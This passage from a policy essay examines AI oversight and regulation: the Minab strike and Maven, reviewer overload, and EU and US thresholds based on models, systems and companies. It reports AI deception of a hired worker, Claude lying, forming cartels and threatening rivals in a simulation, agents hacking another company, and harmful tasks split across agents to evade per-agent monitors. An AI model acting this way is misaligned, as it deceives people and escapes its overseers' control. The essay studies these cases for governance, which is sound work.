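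That is tolerable here because the system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. This list provides much of the safety, because it would limit the damage even if the physician were tired or absent. The same schedule would be reckless for a drug that can kill with one wrong dose.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the deaths at 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts differ. Forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, suggests targets and helps people plan strikes. It also used Claude to scan and summarize documents.

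*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and people familiar with the campaign in attributing the fault to humans. The school was inside a Revolutionary Guard compound, which was probably on a target list that analysts had built over decades. Military lawyers review that list, and other reviewers would normally have checked the target again in the last day or two before the strike. Newer satellite images showed added walls and a separate entrance, and public sources mentioned the school, but reviewers who had only the old information would have seen little reason to doubt the target.

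An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but, according to The Decoder, recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the official target database.

Press reports disagree about how much Maven contributed to the strike. In March, officials told reporters that new technology was an unlikely cause, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. By September, IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) was describing an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly listed reliance on Palantir's system as one cause, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm. The headline goes further than those findings. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school as a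 target.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web reported that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. According to KEYT, lawmakers say the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had held on to it. So it is not publicly known whether Maven suggested the site, how long anyone spent reviewing it, or whether anyone asked for a comparison of old and new images.

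Independent information was the requirement most clearly missing, whether a person or a program proposed the site. Someone who checks a target against the same outdated database can confirm only that the entry was copied correctly. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have for review is "exceedingly small". But even at the campaign's speed, 21 reviewers could have given each of 1,000 targets ten minutes in a single working day, and the US military could easily have found 21 people. Ten minutes with the old record would still not have revealed that the site was a school.

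The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. The added checks could help if they use recent images and public records. If they only summarize the existing database faster, reviewers will have more to read but no new information.

### People who work for the system

People can also be ordinary components that carry out steps the software can't. The Taskrabbit worker who solved a CAPTCHA for an AI system had plenty of time and was free to refuse, but his only information came from the system, which deceived him.

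In Anthropic's Project Vend, a 2025 experiment, Claude ran a small shop in the company's office. It chose products and set prices, and it could email people at the partner company Andon Labs to ask them to restock the shelves. Those people did the physical work, but they could also have ended the experiment, a power over the system that most hired workers would not have.

Drexler mentions Bostrom's concern that a question-answering system might recruit people as unwitting tools. Dividing the work would make this easier. A courier who delivers a package, a technician who mixes an ordinary chemical and a clerk who rents a storage unit may each see nothing wrong. The narrow agents in the consultancy experiment similarly lost track of what their work was for. A plan that relies on such people is as dangerous as one that uses machines in their place.

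Yet outsiders sometimes stop a system that its supervisors have not. During the UK AI Security Institute's tests, a software maintainer refused an agent's malicious code. The maintainer could examine the code directly and decide whether to accept it, and so did not have to rely only on the agent's story.

### What the law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on that output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar control. When a system identifies people remotely from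 their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

The article is strongest on competence and authority to stop. It doesn't set a minimum time for each decision or a maximum number of cases per person, and only its two-person rule comes close to requiring an independent check. Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind barely address whether overseers can realistically meet them at each decision. The Act also exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it would not apply to a European version of Maven.

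Ben Green makes a more fundamental criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies expect of them. The policies then do harm by making flawed algorithms look acceptable and letting agencies and vendors shift the blame to the person at the end of the process. For example, saying that a human makes the final decision identifies someone to hold responsible for a strike, even if that person had no chance of noticing the school.

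Green would require an agency to show that using an algorithm is appropriate, and that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the plan. This is a better standard than only requiring a person to oversee the algorithm, but it could delay an algorithm that makes fewer mistakes than the officials it would replace. An agency could reduce that problem by comparing the algorithm and its proposed oversight with the officials' existing error rate.

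### Designs that give people real control

People can restrain even a very fast system if they set its objective and budget, and if it has to wait for their approval before taking the few actions that nobody can undo. To judge those actions, they need evidence from a source the system does not control. If they had to approve hundreds of routine steps using the system's own summaries, far more of them would lend it legitimacy than would restrain it.

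Whether reviewers can restrain a system also depends on what it does when they don't answer. Under a rule like the 40-second veto in the Hugging Face attack, actions go ahead unless the reviewer stops them in time, so an overloaded reviewer approves everything by default. If the system must wait for approval, overload slows it down and the reviewer keeps control. The delay gives the company a reason to hire more reviewers, but also a reason to stop requiring approval, which is the pressure towards full automation that Carlsmith expected.

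A company can test whether its reviewers restrain an AI agent by planting harmful requests among the agent's ordinary ones, blocking them from taking effect, and recording how many the reviewers refuse. Airports test their security staff in a similar way, by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures of real bags. A reviewer who refused 19 of 20 planted requests would be a real check on the system, even if they approved 93 percent of all requests. Refusing only 2 of the 20 would show that the reviewer was not a real check, even if they were senior and had a clear stop button.

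## What rules should measure: the model, the system or the company

Planted requests show whether reviewers restrain one particular system. Lawmakers who want companies to run such tests have to decide which companies and systems to cover. Most laws on advanced AI base coverage on how the underlying model was trained.

Rules can apply to a trained model, a system built on one or more models, a network of many interacting systems that may have different owners, or a company that trains models, builds systems or does both.

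| Unit | What one can measure | When | Who can measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Computing power used in training; test scores | Before release | The developer, or testers it admits |
| System | What the finished product can do, and what it may do without approval | Before use and after each major change | The firm that built it, or an auditor |
| Network | Traffic between agents; how many of them run the same model | Only while it is running | Platform operators, and regulators who can see their records |
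| Company | Revenue, research spending, security, internal use of AI | At any time | Auditors and regulators |

### What the laws count

Chapter V of the European Union's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other firms' products. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria that include the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

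The Act's separate rules for systems depend mostly on how a system is used. A system that screens job applicants is high-risk and needs human oversight under Article 14, while few duties apply to a video game that uses the same model.

The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to the rules for AI models, partly addresses this gap. Providers who sign it agree to test their riskiest models with scaffolds and tools that match the expected use, and with those that a malicious user could realistically add. The Code lists a model's access to other AI models and its tendency to collude with them as possible sources of risk. The duties still belong to the model's provider, who has to guess what other people will build.

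California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, measures both the model and the company. A company is a "frontier developer" if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the model. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

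Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each frontier model they release. Developers that meet only the compute threshold must publish a less detailed report. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill set no particular standards for these documents and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends this approach, in which companies design their own precautions and the state checks their claims, as a way to gather evidence while the technology changes quickly.

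New York and Illinois also place their main duties on large developers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls Illinois's SB 315 the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. An audit can cover how a company behaves between releases, which a report on a finished model can't.

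The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is mainly about systems. A summary from Sanders' office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly by what a system does or "can easily be modified to exhibit". That definition could cover a model that needs only a scaffold to become dangerous.

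The bill would also ban any system with even one of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), these include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Reason objects that, by the sponsors' own description, leading companies' existing AI already has both. This makes the bill much broader than a ban on a future technology. Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gives it little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress.

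### What companies test before release

Leading developers also set their own rules. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes frameworks in which a developer specifies in advance which abilities would be intolerably risky without safeguards. To test for help with biological weapons, for example, a developer can have novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of an attack and compare those who have the model with those who don't. Such a test already measures a mixed system, because it shows what a person and a model can do together.

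The frameworks also account for scaffolds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for tests with the best scaffolds available and covers agentic systems as well as models if they substantially advance what AI can do. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for testing models with suitable scaffolding so that the results reflect the systems people are likely to build. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a similar provision in 2025, and its February 2026 version added regular reports on the overall risk from the company's models. None of these versions sets a separate threshold for a group of agents.

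System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, contain almost no group tests either, according to Anderson. In August 2026 the exceptions were some basic tests of group ability in the card for Claude Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses.

In the Vending Bench Arena simulation, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds after Anthropic added training meant to help it resist hostile agents. Anthropic blamed this training and some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when it left both out when training Opus 4.8. A developer that tested only one agent at a time might have kept the first kind because it made the model harder to exploit.

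A group test need not be expensive, but the developer has to choose how many agents to run and for how long, and the result may not hold for a larger group or a longer run.

### Three small models and a coordinator

Suppose a firm with 30 employees and $20 million in revenue sells automated security testing. It buys three general-purpose models from three developers, each trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations. One model looks for flaws in code, another writes programs that exploit them, and the third writes emails that trick staff into revealing passwords. The firm's own software chooses the next step and passes results between the models. In a trial on 20 practice networks, no model alone breaks into more than 2, but the combined system breaks into 14.

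Adding up the training gives

3 × 8 × 10²⁴ = 2.4 × 10²⁵,

which is above the European threshold and well below California's. But neither threshold applies to the sum, because the firm has linked the models without training or merging them into a new one. Running a thousand copies of each would not change the figures either, since copying a model takes no training.

| Rule | Does it apply? | Who must report a serious incident? |
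|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | The three developers have basic documentation duties, but no systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designates a model | Nobody |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Only if the firm sells the system for a listed use, such as hiring | The firm, if it does |
| California, New York and Illinois | No, because the firm has trained no frontier model | Nobody |
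| Company frameworks | Only if a supplier has one, and then to that supplier's model | Whoever the supplier's policy names |
| Proposed superintelligence ban | Probably, if the system can get around restrictions to hack computers | Reporting matters less, because the firm could not legally have the system |

If the system escapes a client's network and shuts down a hospital's computers, the hospital can sue the firm, and laws against hacking may apply. But no AI rule in force would have required the firm to test the combination beforehand or report the incident to an AI regulator afterwards.

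The result changes little if the firm replaces its attack-writing model with one from a large frontier developer. That developer must publish its framework and its report on the model. According to LexBlog, California also requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the developer sees only the calls to its own model and may not see the emails or the coordinating software. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues in which monitoring each agent separately failed to catch a harmful task divided among several agents.

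Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model usually becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. In this case the threshold would be about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, an enormous amount for a firm of 30 people. Writing a better coordinator uses no training compute, although it might improve the system's success rate more than retraining a model would.

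### The case for starting with the model

A regulator can track the few companies that train the largest models far more easily than the many thousands of firms that build on them. If one of those models is dangerous, stopping its release protects everyone who would have received it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), nobody can reliably recall the copies.

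A regulator can also estimate training compute before the training has finished:

operations = chips × operations per second × share of that speed achieved × seconds.

If 10,000 chips can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40 percent of that speed, a training run does about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. It would cross the European threshold after 29 days and, if it continued, California's after 289. There is no comparable formula for predicting how dangerous a piece of coordinating software will be.

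The evidence on scaffolds also favours this approach. In METR's tests, commercial scaffolds did no better than simple ones, while newer models did much better than older ones. A developer that tests its model carefully in a competent scaffold should therefore detect much of the danger in products that use only that model. The case for this approach is weaker for products that combine several models, and much weaker if the only reason to test is that training exceeded a certain number of operations.

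### What a compute threshold misses

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10²⁶ operations. Under SB 53, training one model above that threshold is enough to make a company a frontier developer, but the report due at release is only for frontier models. A highly capable model below the threshold may therefore not require a report, even if its developer has trained a larger one.

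The disclosure does not show that every leading model is under the line. One participant in the forum discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that the disclosure is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, having used more. backslashN concluded more broadly that international agreements that depend on monitoring large chip clusters may not slow the spread of dangerous AI for long.

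Efficiency gains make the problem worse every year. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take

10²⁶ / 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴

in three years, below even the European threshold. Lawmakers can lower the number, and the California Department of Technology must review the definitions annually, starting in 2027. But a lower number would also bring in models that are cheap to train and nowhere near the frontier. Legislators would have to keep choosing between missing dangerous models and burdening harmless ones.

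One alternative is to measure how well a model predicts text. Its average error during the main stage of training, called pretraining loss, can forecast its ability at the end of that stage. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but objects that loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards, so two models with the same loss can differ greatly as agents. Loss also does not capture what scaffolds or other models add.

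Testing abilities directly avoids these problems, but a developer cannot test every combination. If customers can choose among 30 models, there are 435 possible pairs and 4,060 possible groups of three, not counting different choices of tools or coordinating software. The security firm has a much easier job because it needs to test only the combination it sells. This is the best argument for giving some duties to whoever assembles a system.

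### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that the main rules for frontier AI should apply to companies, selected by a measure such as their spending on AI research and development. They argue that many of the risks come from what a company does as a whole, including how it protects its models from theft and how it uses them internally. Rules triggered when a particular model crosses a threshold cover these activities poorly. Governments already regulate banks this way, supervising the institutions as well as regulating individual loans.

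The attack on Hugging Face supports rules that apply to the company. A report required when a model is released would have come too late, because most of the agents ran an unreleased model. But an inspector reviewing OpenAI's testing could have discovered the software store that the agents shared.

Outsiders have begun to measure companies in this way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Reason, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in the research. Testing a single model could not have established this, because the acceleration depends on how the company's people, models and computers work together.

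Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measurements that would help the public follow these changes: the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. This would be an improvement, but the company still controls what they can publish. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk, to protect information that could help competitors. A regulator with a legal right to see the evidence could at least check whether it supports the published conclusion.

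A law that regulates the right company can still miss serious incidents if it defines them too narrowly. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack, and that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this gap a mistake. As enacted, the law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A group of agents could break into another company and steal its data without meeting that definition.

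Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal misses the small firm that only assembles systems. If the trigger were $1 billion a year in research spending, the security firm could never reach it, however dangerous its product became. Their approach would provide good supervision of a large supplier's research and security, but none of the firm that makes the final combination. Lowering the trigger enough to include that firm would also include thousands of harmless software companies, and lose the main advantage of choosing companies by size.

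### When no single company is in charge

In some cases, no single party puts the combination together. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report the Australian government commissioned from the Gradient Institute, sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share. In the simplest case, one organization governs every agent. In a federated system, several organizations bring their agents into a shared environment and agree on rules. In an open environment, agents operate over public infrastructure that nobody governs as a whole.

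The security firm starts in the simplest position, because it can switch off all three models and change the software that connects them. If it joins a marketplace where other firms' agents can hire its system, it can still withdraw its own agents but can't inspect theirs. The marketplace could require identification, keep records and suspend an agent. On the open internet, the firm may not know who has hired its system, or whether ten customers are working together.

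Reid and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but their distinction suggests a practical limit on each of the laws above. Auditors can examine a developer and testers can examine a model, but neither can reproduce an agent's future interactions with strangers, so someone has to monitor those interactions as they happen. Platform operators are the obvious candidates, though agents may be able to interact elsewhere. Tomašev and colleagues' proposals for bonds, permanent identities and circuit breakers aim to govern these interactions, but none of the European or American rules discussed here measures the network as a whole.

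### A duty for those who assemble systems

California may extend its rules beyond the largest developers. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies must follow, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. SB 813, which California had already passed, sets up a framework for independent organizations that can assess both models and systems. These measures could close the gap in the example if "AI company" includes firms that only connect other people's models, as the security firm does, but not if it means only firms that train models.

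The recommendations also include verified plans for shutting down dangerous models, and power for the state to order a shutdown in an emergency. An order against a composite system would have to apply to the whole arrangement. If the state shut down only the model that writes exploits, the firm could connect a replacement the same day, and the coordinating software would keep pursuing the same objective.

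A rule for assemblers could apply when a system can do something seriously harmful, such as enter another organization's computers or move large sums of money, without a person's approval. The assembler would have to test the complete combination, keep records of what the agents sent one another, and report incidents even when nobody was hurt. This would be a modest burden for the security firm because it already owns 20 practice networks. A shop whose agent can only draft web pages would have no new duties.

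Deciding what a system is "able" to do is difficult before anyone has tested it. Firms would have a reason not to test, so the rule would have to depend on facts an inspector can check, such as which accounts and tools the software can use and which payments it can make. Those facts are a crude guide to danger, but they describe the assembled system, and a firm cannot change them by buying a model that took less compute to train.

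A criminal group or a hostile intelligence service would ignore such a duty to register its system and report its incidents. The rules that matter for these groups are those on developers, because they affect which models the groups can obtain. Even those rules come too late for a model whose weights are already public.
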